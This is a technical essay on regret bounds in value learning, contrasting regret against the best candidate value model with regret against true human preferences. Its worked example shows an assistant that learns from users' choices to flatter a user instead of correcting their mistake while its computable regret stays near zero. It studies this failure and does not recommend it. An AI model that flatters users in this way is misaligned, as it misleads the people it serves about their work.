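# Regret against the best candidate value model and regret against true human preferences

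## Candidate value models, regret and the two benchmarks

Value learning aims to build systems that infer what people want from evidence about them, usually their choices, and then act on it. In one design, the system starts with a list of guesses about a person's values and shifts weight towards those that predict the person best. Theorems in learning theory bound the regret of such systems, which is the gap between how well the system does and how well some benchmark does.

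Theorists usually measure regret against the best candidate value model. The people who have to live with the system care about how it compares with the best it could have done for them, judged by their true preferences. The two benchmarks agree if one of the candidates is right. If all the candidates are wrong, a system can have very low regret against the best of them and still treat people in ways they would hate.

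### An assistant with three candidates

The system, called the learner, has a list of candidate value models. Each candidate is a function that assigns a value to each option, and serves as a hypothesis about what the person values. The learner watches the person choose and compares the choices with each candidate's predictions.

In this invented example, a user shows an AI assistant a piece of work with a mistake in it. The assistant can flatter the user, correct the mistake or stay silent. The true value of a reply is how good it is for the user by the user's own preferences. The three replies have true values of −2, 3 and 0 respectively. The learner never sees these numbers. It has three candidate value models, $h_1$, $h_2$ and $h_3$.

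| Option | True value | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $h_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flatter | −2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Correct | 3 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Option with the highest value | Correct | Flatter | Flatter | Stay silent |

A candidate recommends whichever option it assigns the highest value, so $h_1$ and $h_2$ recommend flattery and $h_3$ recommends silence. All three rank flattery above correction, but true human preferences rank correction above flattery.

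The learner's evidence is a record of which reply users pick when shown two side by side, with each pair appearing equally often. Users choose flattery over correction 60% of the time, flattery over silence 90% of the time, and correction over silence 80% of the time. Flattery therefore wins most often, even though it is the worst of the three replies for the people who pick it, which is a plausible assumption about how people respond to praise.

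### From values to choices

A list of values does not by itself predict behaviour. Someone who values correction at 3 and silence at 0 might pick correction every time, most of the time, or only when paying attention. So the learner also needs a choice model, an assumed rule for how values lead to observed choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, make the same point about inferring preferences from behaviour in general. They list the usual rules: optimal choice, "Boltzmann-rational" choice (better options are exponentially more likely, but mistakes happen), and causal entropy maximisation (a related rule for sequences of decisions). They add that the real relation between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than any of these.

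For choices between two options the standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, describe it as the foundation of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that trains chatbots on people's comparisons of their answers. If $V(a)$ is the value of option $a$, the probability that the person picks $a$ over $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(V(a) - V(b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

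Two options of equal value each get a probability of 0.5. If one option's value is higher by 1, that option gets a probability of 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, the probability is 0.95.

The formula depends only on the difference between the values, so adding 100 to every value in the table leaves every predicted choice the same. Comparisons can therefore reveal values only up to an additive constant, a limit that *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) has to work around in its proofs. The constant does not matter here because it does not change which option has the highest value, and it cancels in every regret below that involves values, since each of these subtracts one value from another.

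The assumption that choices come from a single value function is more troublesome. Raheja and Pochhi note that people sometimes prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and that different people prefer different things.

A candidate value model together with a choice model yields a forecast. Write $p_h(y)$ for the probability that candidate $h$, with its choice model, gives to an observed choice $y$. The learner can combine these forecasts in a mixture, a weighted combination of the candidates whose weights depend on how well each one predicts. If $w_t(h)$ is the weight of candidate $h$ before choice number $t$, the mixture's own forecast and the update after seeing the choice $y_t$ are

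$$q_t(y) = \sum_h w_t(h)\, p_h(y), \qquad w_{t+1}(h) = \frac{w_t(h)\, p_h(y_t)}{q_t(y_t)}.$$

This is Bayes' rule. If two candidates start with equal weight, and one gave a probability of 0.8 to what the user did while the other gave 0.4, their weights become two thirds and one third. A candidate gains weight by predicting the user's choices, and the update contains no term for how well things turn out for the user.

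A problem is realizable if one of the candidates is exactly right, and the class of candidates is misspecified if all of them are wrong. With a choice model, "right" can refer to a candidate's values or to its forecasts of people's choices. A candidate can have the correct values (up to the constant) and still forecast badly if people do not choose the way the choice model assumes. It can also forecast choices very well with values that are badly off, if people tend to choose what they would not want on reflection. The three candidates in the example all have the wrong values, so the class is misspecified.

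### Four kinds of regret

The learner acts by following a policy, which is a rule for picking options. The example has only one situation, so a policy is a choice of reply or a set of probabilities over replies. Let $V^*(\pi)$ be the average true value of a policy $\pi$, and $V_h(\pi)$ its average value according to candidate $h$. Let $\pi^*$ be the available policy with the highest $V^*$, $\pi_h$ the one with the highest $V_h$, and $\pi$ the policy the learner follows.

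Most of the confusion about what regret theorems prove comes from using one word for four quantities.

Prediction regret concerns forecasts only. After $T$ observed choices it is

$$R_{\text{pred}} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log q_t(y_t) \;-\; \min_h \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\log p_h(y_t).$$

Each term is a log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a forecast of 0.9 for something that then happens has a loss of about 0.1, and a forecast of 0.1 has a loss of about 2.3. The losses are computed on users' recorded choices, and the benchmark is the candidate that predicted those choices best. The formula includes neither $V^*$ nor any policy, so a learner could have zero prediction regret without ever acting on anyone's behalf.

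In-class regret concerns action:

$$R_{\text{class}} = \max_h V^*(\pi_h) - V^*(\pi).$$

In-class regret is measured in true value, but its benchmark is only the best policy that some candidate recommends. Prediction regret uses the candidate that best predicts people's choices, which need not be the candidate whose advice does them the most good. In-class regret can also be negative, because a learner that averages its candidates may choose a compromise that none of them recommends and that is better for people than any of their recommendations.

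*Bandit Algorithms*, Lattimore and Szepesvári's textbook on learning by trial and error, defines regret in this second way, as the reward that the best policy in a "competitor class" would have collected minus the reward that the learner collects. Its framework assumes that the learner observes its reward in every round. But a learner that watches people choose sees only their choices, and must infer values from those choices using a choice model that may be wrong.

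Model-scored regret puts one of the candidates in charge of the marking:

$$R_h = V_h(\pi_h) - V_h(\pi).$$

The regret for candidate $h$ is how far the learner falls short of the optimum, as measured by $h$'s own values. Averaging these regrets over the candidates, using the learner's initial weights, gives a Bayesian regret. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an essay on what learning theory can prove about agents in general environments, defines regret similarly. Its hypotheses are possible environments rather than possible values, but each hypothesis also provides the standard for its own regret.

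The essay also gives an example of a policy that has low regret under every hypothesis but can still behave badly. An agent has two actions, one always worse than the other. All its hypotheses are bandits, environments in which each observation depends only on the current action. The policy plays the worse action as long as the observations follow a particular regular pattern, and switches permanently to the better action the first time they break it. In any bandit the pattern is very likely to break soon, so the policy has low regret under every hypothesis in the class. In an environment that keeps producing the pattern, however, it plays the worse action forever. The essay concedes that the policy looks contrived, but even a contrived policy is enough to refute the hope that low regret inside a class always brings good behaviour outside it.

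True regret is the last of the four:

$$R_{\text{true}} = V^*(\pi^*) - V^*(\pi).$$

Regret against true human preferences is the true value of the best available policy minus the true value of the policy chosen. The best available policy may be one that no candidate value model recommends. This regret can never be negative, and it is the one that matters to the user whose work contains the mistake.

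In-class regret and true regret both subtract $V^*(\pi)$, so they differ only in their first term. True regret is at least as large because $\pi^*$ is at least as good as any policy a candidate recommends. The difference between them, the approximation error, does not depend on what the learner does, and it is zero if some candidate recommends a best policy. Lattimore and Szepesvári similarly note, for their own setting, that regret against a competitor class becomes regret against the optimum when the class is large enough to include the optimal policy for every possible environment. For value models, zero approximation error requires somewhat less than realizability, since a candidate can have the wrong numbers and still rank the right option first. Even this weaker condition fails in the assistant example.

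An engineer with the list of candidates and a log of user choices can compute the prediction regret exactly. For model-scored regret, the engineer needs only the candidates and the learner's policy. But in-class regret and true regret both depend on $V^*$, which nobody has written down, so it is tempting to report one of the computable regrets in their place. Statisticians who choose policies from fitted models face the same temptation, and *Policy Learning with Network-Shaping Assignments* (2026) addresses it by separating the regret under an approximate value from the discrepancy between the approximate value and the true one.

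### Why learning theory adopted a relative benchmark

Theorists had good reasons, unrelated to human values, for measuring a learner against the best candidate on a list, even though every candidate could be worthless.

Early learning theory used an absolute benchmark. In the probably approximately correct (PAC) model, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984, a target function from a known class labels the examples, and the learner succeeds if it ends up close to the target. But in *Toward Efficient Agnostic Learning*, Kearns, Schapire and Sellie (1994) pointed out that people who apply machine learning rarely assume the target comes from a known class. They search a limited space of hypotheses for the best approximation, which may still have a large error if the target is too complex.

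Kearns and colleagues built on a decision-theoretic model of learning that David Haussler had published in 1992, and set out to assume virtually nothing about the target. They called this agnostic learning, because the designer gives up the belief that nature has a simple explanation. But without a target, "close to the target" is no longer a usable goal. In their words, nearness to it "may be impossible or undefined". They needed something else to measure against, and introduced a "touchstone class" $\mathcal{T}$ for the purpose. The learner succeeds if, with high probability, it outputs a hypothesis $g$ with

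$$\mathbb{E}[L(g)] \;\le\; \min_{f \in \mathcal{T}} \mathbb{E}[L(f)] + \varepsilon,$$

where $L$ is the loss on a random example and $\varepsilon$ is a margin that the user of the algorithm may set as small as they like, at the cost of more data. The general name for a class in this role is a comparator class, the set of models or policies that provides the standard for the learner's performance. The inequality controls $\varepsilon$. It puts no limit on the minimum over $\mathcal{T}$, and if the best member of the class is wrong 40% of the time, a learner that is wrong 41% of the time has done its job.

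Agnostic learning in this form still assumes that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. Work on prediction with expert advice dropped that assumption too. In *How to Use Expert Advice* (1997), Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues consider a forecaster who predicts each morning whether it will rain, after hearing from a fixed set of experts. They assume nothing about the weather, so no forecaster can beat random guessing in the worst case, but a forecaster can still do well relative to the experts. If the weather looks random to the forecaster, it will mostly look random to the experts too, and none of them will do much better. If one expert has spotted a pattern, the forecaster can notice that expert's success and start copying their predictions.

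Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues turn this into an algorithm whose expected number of mistakes over $T$ days exceeds that of the best of $N$ experts by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{T \ln(N+1)}{2}} + \frac{\log_2(N+1)}{2},$$

whatever the weather does. For three experts and 1,000 days this works out at about 27 mistakes. That is impressive for a result with no assumptions about the weather. What it is worth depends on the experts. If the best of them is wrong on 50 days, the forecaster is wrong on about 77 at most, which is excellent. If the best of them is wrong on 470 days, the forecaster may be wrong on 497, and could have tossed a coin. The theorem is equally true in both cases and the regret is equally small.

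Lattimore and Szepesvári remark that the assumption of a stable world does not quite disappear when rewards can follow any sequence. Theorists no longer make this assumption about the rewards, but it returns in the definition of regret, which compares the learner only with policies that pick the same action in every round. The set of policies used for comparison, called the comparator class, replaces a belief about the world. If the class matches the world poorly, the theorem still holds but is less useful.

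Writers on AI alignment adopted the relative benchmark along with the theorems. *Online guarantees and AI control*, an essay on how to reason about AI systems before anyone has built them, defines a good predictor as one that predicts as well as the best predictor in some comparison class, such as every strategy a living human could carry out or every linear classifier. The essay prefers "online" guarantees, which hold for any sequence of data, to "batch" guarantees, which require new cases to come from the same distribution as the training data. It argues that real-world data collected after training will normally come from a different distribution.

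A guarantee relative to human strategies gives some information about absolute performance, because people have a fair idea of how well humans predict. A guarantee relative to a list of candidate value models gives less. Designers write such a list because they don't know what people value, so they can't readily tell how good the best model on it is.

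## What a regret bound for a mixture proves

A Bayesian mixture's total log loss exceeds that of any candidate $h$ by at most $\ln(1/w_h)$, where $w_h = w_1(h)$ is the prior weight of $h$, before the first observed choice. This relative guarantee holds for any number of choices and takes only a few lines to prove.

### The proof

Start from the update rule, in which a candidate's new weight is its old weight times $p_h(y_t)/q_t(y_t)$, and solve it for the mixture's forecast:

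$$q_t(y_t) = p_h(y_t)\,\frac{w_t(h)}{w_{t+1}(h)}.$$

Take minus the logarithm of both sides:

$$-\ln q_t(y_t) = -\ln p_h(y_t) + \ln w_{t+1}(h) - \ln w_t(h).$$

Now add up over all $T$ choices. Every weight between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel and leave

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln q_t(y_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} -\ln p_h(y_t) \;=\; \ln\frac{w_{T+1}(h)}{w_h}.$$

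No weight can exceed 1, so the right-hand side is at most $\ln(1/w_h)$, which is the bound. (If $h$ gave a probability of zero to something that happened, its loss is infinite and there is nothing to prove.)

The last equation is exact, so the mixture's excess loss over a candidate equals the logarithm of the factor by which that candidate's weight has grown. For example, the mixture has lost 0.69 more than the candidate if the weight has doubled, and 0.69 less if it has halved.

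Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2026), in *Online Universal Learning from Information-theoretic Perspective*, prove the same bound for any finite class and any sequence of yes-or-no outcomes. For $N$ equally weighted candidates, the bound is $\ln N$. They connect it to data compression, where a program that gives a record probability $Q$ can store it in about $-\log_2 Q$ bits, so excess log loss corresponds to extra file length. For three candidates, the extra length is at most $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58 bits, which is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one of them.

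A more sophisticated forecaster would not do much better than the mixture. Wu and colleagues give an exact formula for the smallest worst-case regret that any forecaster can achieve when it knows the questions in advance. This regret is the logarithm of a sum over all possible records of answers, where each term is the probability that the best-fitting candidate gives to that record. For $N$ candidates the sum is at most $N$. In the assistant example it approaches 3 as the record grows, because it is almost always possible to tell which candidate generated a long record.

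The proof uses the weights, the candidates' forecasts and the choices people made. It assumes nothing about where those choices came from, and it never uses the true probabilities or the true values $V^*$. The bound therefore holds even when every candidate is wrong, but it doesn't measure how wrong they are.

### The assistant's losses

The table below gives the average log loss of each candidate in the assistant example under the Bradley-Terry rule. For example, users choose flattery over correction 60% of the time, and $h_1$ assigns that choice a probability of $\sigma(2) = 0.88$, so its average loss on that pair is $0.6 \times 0.127 + 0.4 \times 2.127 = 0.927$.

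| Forecaster | Flatter or correct | Flatter or stay silent | Correct or stay silent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True percentages | 0.673 | 0.325 | 0.500 | 0.499 |
| $h_1$ | 0.927 | 0.349 | 0.513 | 0.596 |
| $h_2$ | 0.927 | 0.413 | 1.113 | 0.818 |
| $h_3$ | 0.713 | 1.213 | 1.727 | 1.218 |

The top row shows the loss of an ideal forecaster who knows the three percentages exactly. This forecaster still loses 0.499 per comparison, because users do not always make the same choice. No forecaster who sees only which pair is offered can have a lower average loss.

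With equal priors, the mixture's total loss is at most $\ln 3 = 1.10$ more than $h_1$'s, however many comparisons there are. But $h_1$'s expected loss stays 0.097 above the floor per comparison. After 1,000 comparisons, its expected total is about 97 above the floor, and the mixture's is at most about 98 above it. The theorem limits only the mixture's excess over $h_1$, not the 97. Nearly all of the 97 comes from comparing flattery with correction, the pair that matters most to the user with the mistake. On the two pairs that include silence, $h_1$ is close to the floor.

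If we delete $h_1$ from the list, two candidates remain, and the bound falls from $\ln 3$ to $\ln 2$, or 0.69. But the forecasts become much worse, because the best remaining candidate loses 0.818 per comparison. If we delete $h_2$ as well, the regret is exactly zero, since a mixture of one candidate is that candidate. The learner then loses 1.218 per comparison, whereas it would lose only 0.693 by giving every choice a probability of one half.

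The obvious response is to make the list longer, and the price of doing so is low. A million equally weighted candidates cost at most $\ln 1{,}000{,}000 = 13.8$ in total. Wu and colleagues also cover classes with infinitely many members. Suppose that the value of a reply is a weighted sum of $d$ features, that the vector of weights has length at most $R$, and that the features of any two replies differ by a vector of length at most 1. For Bradley-Terry forecasts, their bound on the worst-case regret works out at

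$$d \ln\!\left(\frac{RT}{2d} + 1\right) + 2d.$$

With ten features, $R = 5$ and 10,000 comparisons, this is about 98, or 0.01 per comparison. A longer list or a richer class helps if it contains a better forecaster. Otherwise, the learner incurs a little more regret against the same poor benchmark.

### Bounded losses and the Hedge algorithm

Log loss is unusually kind to mixtures. For other losses the total regret usually grows with time, although more slowly than time itself.

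The standard algorithm is Hedge, also called exponential weights. In each round the learner picks one of $N$ candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and follows it. The learner incurs that candidate's loss, which is between 0 and 1, and then observes every candidate's loss. It multiplies each candidate's weight by $e^{-\eta \times \text{loss}}$, where $\eta$ is a learning rate that the designer sets.

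The proof follows the total weight $W$, which starts at $N$. In each round $\ln W$ falls by at least $\eta$ times the learner's expected loss, minus a correction of at most $\eta^2/8$ that comes from a standard inequality called Hoeffding's lemma. At the end, $W$ is at least as large as the weight of the best candidate alone, which is $e^{-\eta L^*}$ if $L^*$ is that candidate's total loss. Writing $L$ for the learner's expected total loss and putting these facts together gives

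$$-\eta L^* \le \ln N - \eta L + \frac{\eta^2 T}{8}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad L - L^* \le \frac{\ln N}{\eta} + \frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

A small learning rate makes the first term of the final bound large, because the learner takes a long time to leave bad candidates. A large learning rate makes the second term large, because the learner overreacts to single rounds. The best compromise is $\eta = \sqrt{8 \ln N / T}$, which yields

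$$L - L^* \le \sqrt{\frac{T}{2} \ln N}.$$

For 10,000 rounds and 10 candidates, the learning rate is 0.043 and the two terms are about 54 each. The regret is therefore at most about 107 units of loss, or 0.011 per round. Running four times as many rounds doubles the bound on total regret and halves the bound on average regret per round. The bound limits only the total, so it doesn't show how the regret is distributed across rounds.

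The bound depends on the learner's randomness. Wu and colleagues consider two candidates, one that always predicts "yes" and one that always predicts "no". If the learner's rule is deterministic, an opponent who knows it can make the learner wrong in every round. One of the two candidates is still right in at least half the rounds, so the learner's regret is at least $T/2$.

If the designer knew that one candidate never made a mistake, the learner could have a much stronger guarantee, an absolute limit on its number of mistakes. It would predict with the majority of the remaining candidates and remove every candidate that got the answer wrong. Each mistake by the learner would remove at least half of the list, so with ten candidates it would make at most three mistakes. But one odd choice by one user can permanently remove the best candidate, and in the assistant example users go against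 their own majority on flattery and correction 40% of the time. Hedge tolerates such choices because it reduces weights without removing any candidate, but it loses the absolute limit.

Hedge also requires observed losses, so the assistant can run it on forecasting errors but not on the true value of its replies.

### Certainty about the closest wrong candidate

If no candidate is right, the weights have to go somewhere. Bayes' rule gives the odds between two candidates directly:

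$$\ln\frac{w_{T+1}(h_1)}{w_{T+1}(h_2)} = \ln\frac{w_1(h_1)}{w_1(h_2)} + \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln\frac{p_{h_1}(y_t)}{p_{h_2}(y_t)}.$$

With equal priors, the first term on the right is zero. Each comparison adds, on average, the difference between the two candidates' log losses, which is $0.818 - 0.596 = 0.222$. After 100 comparisons, the expected log odds are about 22, or odds of around four billion to one. Chance typically shifts the log odds by about 6, which is too little to matter here. The learner is then almost certain of $h_1$, which assigns a probability of 88% to a choice that users make 60% of the time and ranks flattery above every other reply.

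Statisticians describe the winner using Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If $P$ is the true distribution of choices, then

$$D(P \,\|\, p_h) = \sum_y P(y) \ln \frac{P(y)}{p_h(y)}.$$

This is the extra log loss per observation from using $h$'s forecasts in place of the true probabilities. Averaged over the three pairs, it is 0.097 for $h_1$, 0.318 for $h_2$ and 0.718 for $h_3$. The candidate with the smallest divergence also has the smallest average log loss, so "closest to the truth" here means best at forecasting choices.

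*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) gives conditions under which the weights become confined to a certain set of candidates. That set contains only the true value when the model is correct, but it may contain several candidates when the model is wrong, and the weights then need not settle down within it.

An invented example shows how that can happen. A learner has two equally wrong models of a fair coin, one giving heads a probability of 0.75 and the other 0.25. Each toss moves the log odds between them up or down by $\ln 3$, so the log odds follow a random walk. After 100 tosses, the odds are at least 81 to 1 in favour of one model about three times out of four. The learner therefore spends most of its time confident in one of two equally bad models, and chance determines which one. Over a longer run, the favourite will change repeatedly.

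When a single model is closest to the truth, the posterior (the distribution of weights after seeing the data) usually gathers around it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*, prove this for closeness measured by KL divergence, even in very large classes. Their theorem assumes independent observations, and its main conditions are that the prior puts enough weight near the closest model and that the class is not too complex for the amount of data. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples showing that the usual condition on the prior is not enough by itself when the model is wrong.

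The closest wrong model is sometimes good enough. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a Bayesian who wrongly assumes normally distributed noise can still recover the correct regression curve, which is the average outcome for each input. Similarly, a wrong model of human choices would be good enough if its errors didn't affect how it ranks replies. KL divergence doesn't guarantee this, because it measures how well the model predicts choices, and the choices themselves may favour the wrong reply.

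*Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026), a review of the field, explains that more data generally does not remove the effect of a wrong model, although it does reduce the influence of a bad prior in models with finitely many parameters. The review also notes that a wrong model makes the posterior's measure of uncertainty unreliable. When the model is correct, a 95% interval computed from a large sample contains the true parameter in about 95% of repeated samples. When the model is wrong, the interval centres on the parameter value that brings the model closest to the truth, and typically has the wrong width even for covering that value. A narrow posterior is therefore evidence that one candidate has predicted better than the others, but poor evidence that it is a good model.

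The loss also affects which wrong candidate does best. Log loss grows without limit as the probability given to what happened approaches zero, so a candidate that gave it a probability of 0.001 incurs a loss of 6.9 from that one observation. Jewson points out that removing one outlier can therefore lead to very different conclusions. He reviews methods that replace log loss with something less sensitive. Many of these would find the right parameters if the model were correct, but when it is wrong they produce different parameters from the same data.

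### Counting the weight of nearby candidates

The bound $\ln(1/w_h)$ can be too large to be useful for a very large class, because any single candidate may have a tiny prior weight. Feder, Urbanke and Fogel (2025) improve on it in *The Universality Lens* by counting the total prior weight of all candidates near the target. They use the result to explain why neural networks with far more parameters than training examples can still learn well.

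Suppose that the true distribution is in the class, and let $\Theta_0$ be the set of candidates whose KL divergence from it is at most $\varepsilon^2$ per observation. If $w(\Theta_0)$ is the total prior weight of this set, then the mixture's expected regret per observation over $n$ observations is at most

$$\varepsilon^2 + \frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{1}{w(\Theta_0)}.$$

The argument resembles the proof above. Dropping every candidate outside $\Theta_0$ can only lower the probability that the mixture gives to the data. The lost weight adds at most $\ln(1/w(\Theta_0))$ to the total regret, and the remaining candidates add at most $\varepsilon^2$ per observation because they are all close to the truth.

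The reduction can be large. If a class has 10,000 equally weighted candidates and 2,000 of them make nearly the same forecasts as the right one, the constant term in the regret bound is $\ln 5 \approx 1.6$ rather than $\ln 10{,}000 \approx 9.2$. Feder and colleagues argue that neural networks have this property strongly, because many different parameter settings produce the same behaviour. A simple pattern then has a large prior weight and takes little data to learn.

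This form of the guarantee is absolute for forecasting, since the benchmark is the true distribution. It holds only if that distribution is in the class, an assumption Feder and colleagues consider "arguably not too restrictive" for large, flexible models. Jewson warns, however, that nobody can rule out misspecification even in some very complex models.

Feder and colleagues also sketch what happens without the assumption. They replace the truth with the candidate closest to it in KL divergence, both in the definition of $\Theta_0$ and in the benchmark, and the bound keeps its form. They leave the detailed derivation to future work. If the derivation holds as sketched, the guarantee is again relative, and a large prior weight near the closest candidate means only that the learner will find that candidate quickly.

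### Mixtures that predict better than every candidate

A mixture can also do better than the benchmark. In the assistant example, a fixed blend that takes 92% of its forecast from $h_1$ and 8% from $h_3$ has a loss of 0.586 per comparison, against 0.596 for $h_1$ alone. Adding $h_3$ helps, even though it is the worst forecaster of the three, because $h_1$ is overconfident and $h_3$ disagrees with it. The blend lowers the forecast of flattery over silence from 95% to 90%, which is correct, and brings the forecast of flattery over correction a little closer to 60%.

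A learner is proper if it must predict with a single member of the class, and improper if it may use something else, such as a mixture. Duchi, Marsden and Valiant (2021), in *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning*, show that this difference matters most when the class does not contain the true distribution. They measure misspecification by $\gamma$, the largest gap between the probabilities that the true distribution and a nearby member of the class assign to the same event. For a broad set of losses and models, a proper learner's worst-case regret after $n$ observations grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\gamma n}$. A suitable mixture has regret of at most order $d \log n$, where $d$ is the number of parameters, whatever the value of $\gamma$.

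Their results for logistic regression apply most directly here because it uses the same S-shaped curve as the Bradley-Terry rule. When the model can make very confident forecasts, a proper learner may not improve on the slow rate until the number of observations is exponentially large in the size of the parameters and inputs. Slightly more confidence barely reduces the loss when a confident forecast is right, but the loss is large when it is wrong, so a small fraction of unexpected outcomes adds a lot to the total. Blending several forecasts reduces that confidence.

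A mixture can sometimes do far better than the benchmark. Duchi and colleagues give an example in which the best single member has no predictive power and a mixture of two members has zero loss. They also give examples in which mixing doesn't help.

Ordinary Bayesian updating tends to lose this gain. Duchi and colleagues prove that, if the class has a unique best member and some smoothness conditions hold, the mixture's forecasts converge to those of the single best-fitting member. The assistant's forecasts likewise converge to those of $h_1$. After 100 comparisons, the expected log odds of $h_1$ over $h_3$ are about 62, so $h_3$ has far less than the 8% weight that would improve the forecasts. By the exact equation from the proof, as the weight of $h_1$ approaches 1, the mixture's total loss approaches $\ln 3$ more than that of $h_1$. The fixed blend's total loss would be about 10.5 below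 that of $h_1$ after 1,000 comparisons, and the gap would keep growing.

A designer can recover the gain by treating every possible blend as a candidate. For blends of two forecasters, Wu and colleagues prove a regret bound of about $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln T$ plus smaller terms, measured against the best blend. This benchmark is better than any original candidate, but it is still limited to the class of blends. The 92% blend remains 0.086 above the floor, and both of its value models rank flattery above correction.

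### When Bayesian updating misses the best candidate

Unlike in the cases so far, the learner can fail to find the best candidate even when there is exactly one. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, built a simple statistical problem in which the posterior moves away from the best model as the data accumulate.

The learner predicts a number $Y$ from an input $X$. A fair coin toss determines how each data point is generated. On heads, $X$ is drawn at random between $-1$ and $1$, and $Y$ is pure noise with mean zero. On tails, $X$ and $Y$ are both exactly zero. The best prediction of $Y$ is therefore always zero. The learner's candidates are curves of increasing complexity, such as polynomials of degree 0 to 50, and each candidate assumes the same amount of noise everywhere. That assumption is the only thing wrong with the class.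 The flat line at zero, with a suitable average noise level, is the best candidate in both KL divergence and squared error, and the simple model that contains it has a substantial prior weight.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, the posterior nevertheless shifted to ever more complex models as the sample grew. With polynomials and 100 data points, the average curve wiggled visibly and predicted badly. The exact zeros caused the trouble, even though they lie right on the correct line. When Grünwald and van Ommen removed them, ordinary Bayesian updating worked very well.

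The log-loss bound holds throughout, and the mixture forecasts far better in log loss than its best member, which Grünwald and van Ommen call hypercompression. The complex curves agree with each other near $X = 0$ and disagree elsewhere, so their blend is precise near zero and vague away from it. The data have this pattern, and no single candidate can express it. By the equation from the proof, a candidate loses nearly all its weight when the mixture beats it by a wide margin. If the mixture's total log loss falls 20 below the simple model's, the simple model's weight must have shrunk by a factor of $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million.

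This is a problem for someone who wants a good prediction of $Y$, though not for a statistician who cares only about log loss. The mixture achieves its excellent log loss by putting its weight on curves with poor squared error. Good performance on the loss in the theorem did not carry over to a closely related task, even though the same candidate was best at both.

Grünwald and van Ommen propose slowing the learning by raising each candidate's likelihood to a power $\eta$ before updating. With $\eta = 1$ this is ordinary Bayes, and with $\eta = 0$ the weights never change. Their method, SafeBayes, learns $\eta$ from the data and tends to pick a small value when the ordinary posterior stays spread over many candidates. In the polynomial experiment it chose about 0.4 and predicted well. Across their experiments it did much better than ordinary Bayes when the model was wrong, and hardly worse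 when the model was right. Choosing $\eta$ by Bayesian methods did not work nearly as well.

Grünwald and van Ommen demonstrate this failure on artificial data but do not prove it, and they say that its occurrence in real data needs further study. In a related test with a single large but finite model, ordinary Bayes eventually found the best candidate, but it needed far more data than it would have with a correct model.

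SafeBayes addresses the failure to find the best candidate, but it doesn't help when the best candidate is itself bad. With $\eta = 0.4$, the assistant's expected log odds for $h_1$ over $h_2$ after 100 comparisons are about 9 instead of 22, which still means odds of roughly 7,000 to one. After 250 comparisons, the expected log odds reach 22.

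## Splitting the shortfall into approximation error and estimation error

True regret has two possible causes. The list may contain no candidate that recommends a good policy, or the learner may fail to follow the best policy that the list offers. To separate them, start from the definition of true regret, then subtract and add back the true value of the best policy that any candidate recommends:

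$$V^*(\pi^*) - V^*(\pi) = \underbrace{\Big[V^*(\pi^*) - \max_h V^*(\pi_h)\Big]}_{\text{approximation error}} + \underbrace{\Big[\max_h V^*(\pi_h) - V^*(\pi)\Big]}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

The approximation error does not depend on the learner's policy, so only a different list of candidate value models can reduce it, not more data or a better algorithm. The estimation error is the in-class regret, which the learner can reduce by following a better policy.

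Economists split regret in the same way. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan (2016), in *Model Selection for Treatment Choice*, consider a planner who uses trial data to decide who should receive a treatment, such as a scholarship. School policy might allow only rules that set a grade threshold. Mbakop and Tabord-Meehan measure the planner's regret against the best permitted rule, which is "not necessarily the first-best unrestricted optimum". If grades are a poor guide to who would benefit, the planner can have almost no regret by this measure and still give the scholarships to the wrong students.

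### The split in the assistant example

After 100 comparisons, the assistant's mixture has nearly all its weight on $h_1$, so the assistant flatters the user, which has a true value of −2. Correcting the user's mistake would have been worth 3. The best reply that any candidate ranks first is silence, which is $h_3$'s top-ranked reply and is worth 0.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
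| True regret | 3 − (−2) | 5 |
| Approximation error | 3 − 0 | 3 |
| Estimation error | 0 − (−2) | 2 |
| Regret scored by $h_1$ | 3 − 3 | 0 |
| Prediction regret per comparison | at most $\ln 3 / T$ | approaches 0 |

The true regret is as large as it can be, because flattery is the worst of the three replies. Even a learner that always followed the best advice on the list would have a true regret of 3. But the two regrets an engineer could compute are both zero or close to it.

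The example also shows that "best candidate" can mean either the candidate that predicts best or the one that leads to the best reply. Here $h_1$ predicts best and $h_3$ predicts worst, but following $h_3$ leads to the best reply, since silence is worth more to the user than flattery. A learner that is guaranteed to predict nearly as well as the best predictor ends up following $h_1$, and so gives the worst reply.

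This means that some of the estimation error can be permanent. Let $\hat h$ be the candidate with the lowest expected log loss. Then

$$\max_h V^*(\pi_h) - V^*(\pi) = \Big[\max_h V^*(\pi_h) - V^*(\pi_{\hat h})\Big] + \Big[V^*(\pi_{\hat h}) - V^*(\pi)\Big].$$

More comparisons bring the learner's policy closer to $\pi_{\hat h}$, which shrinks the difference between $V^*(\pi_{\hat h})$ and $V^*(\pi)$. They don't change the gap between the best advice and the best predictor's advice. In the example that gap is 2, which is all of the estimation error.

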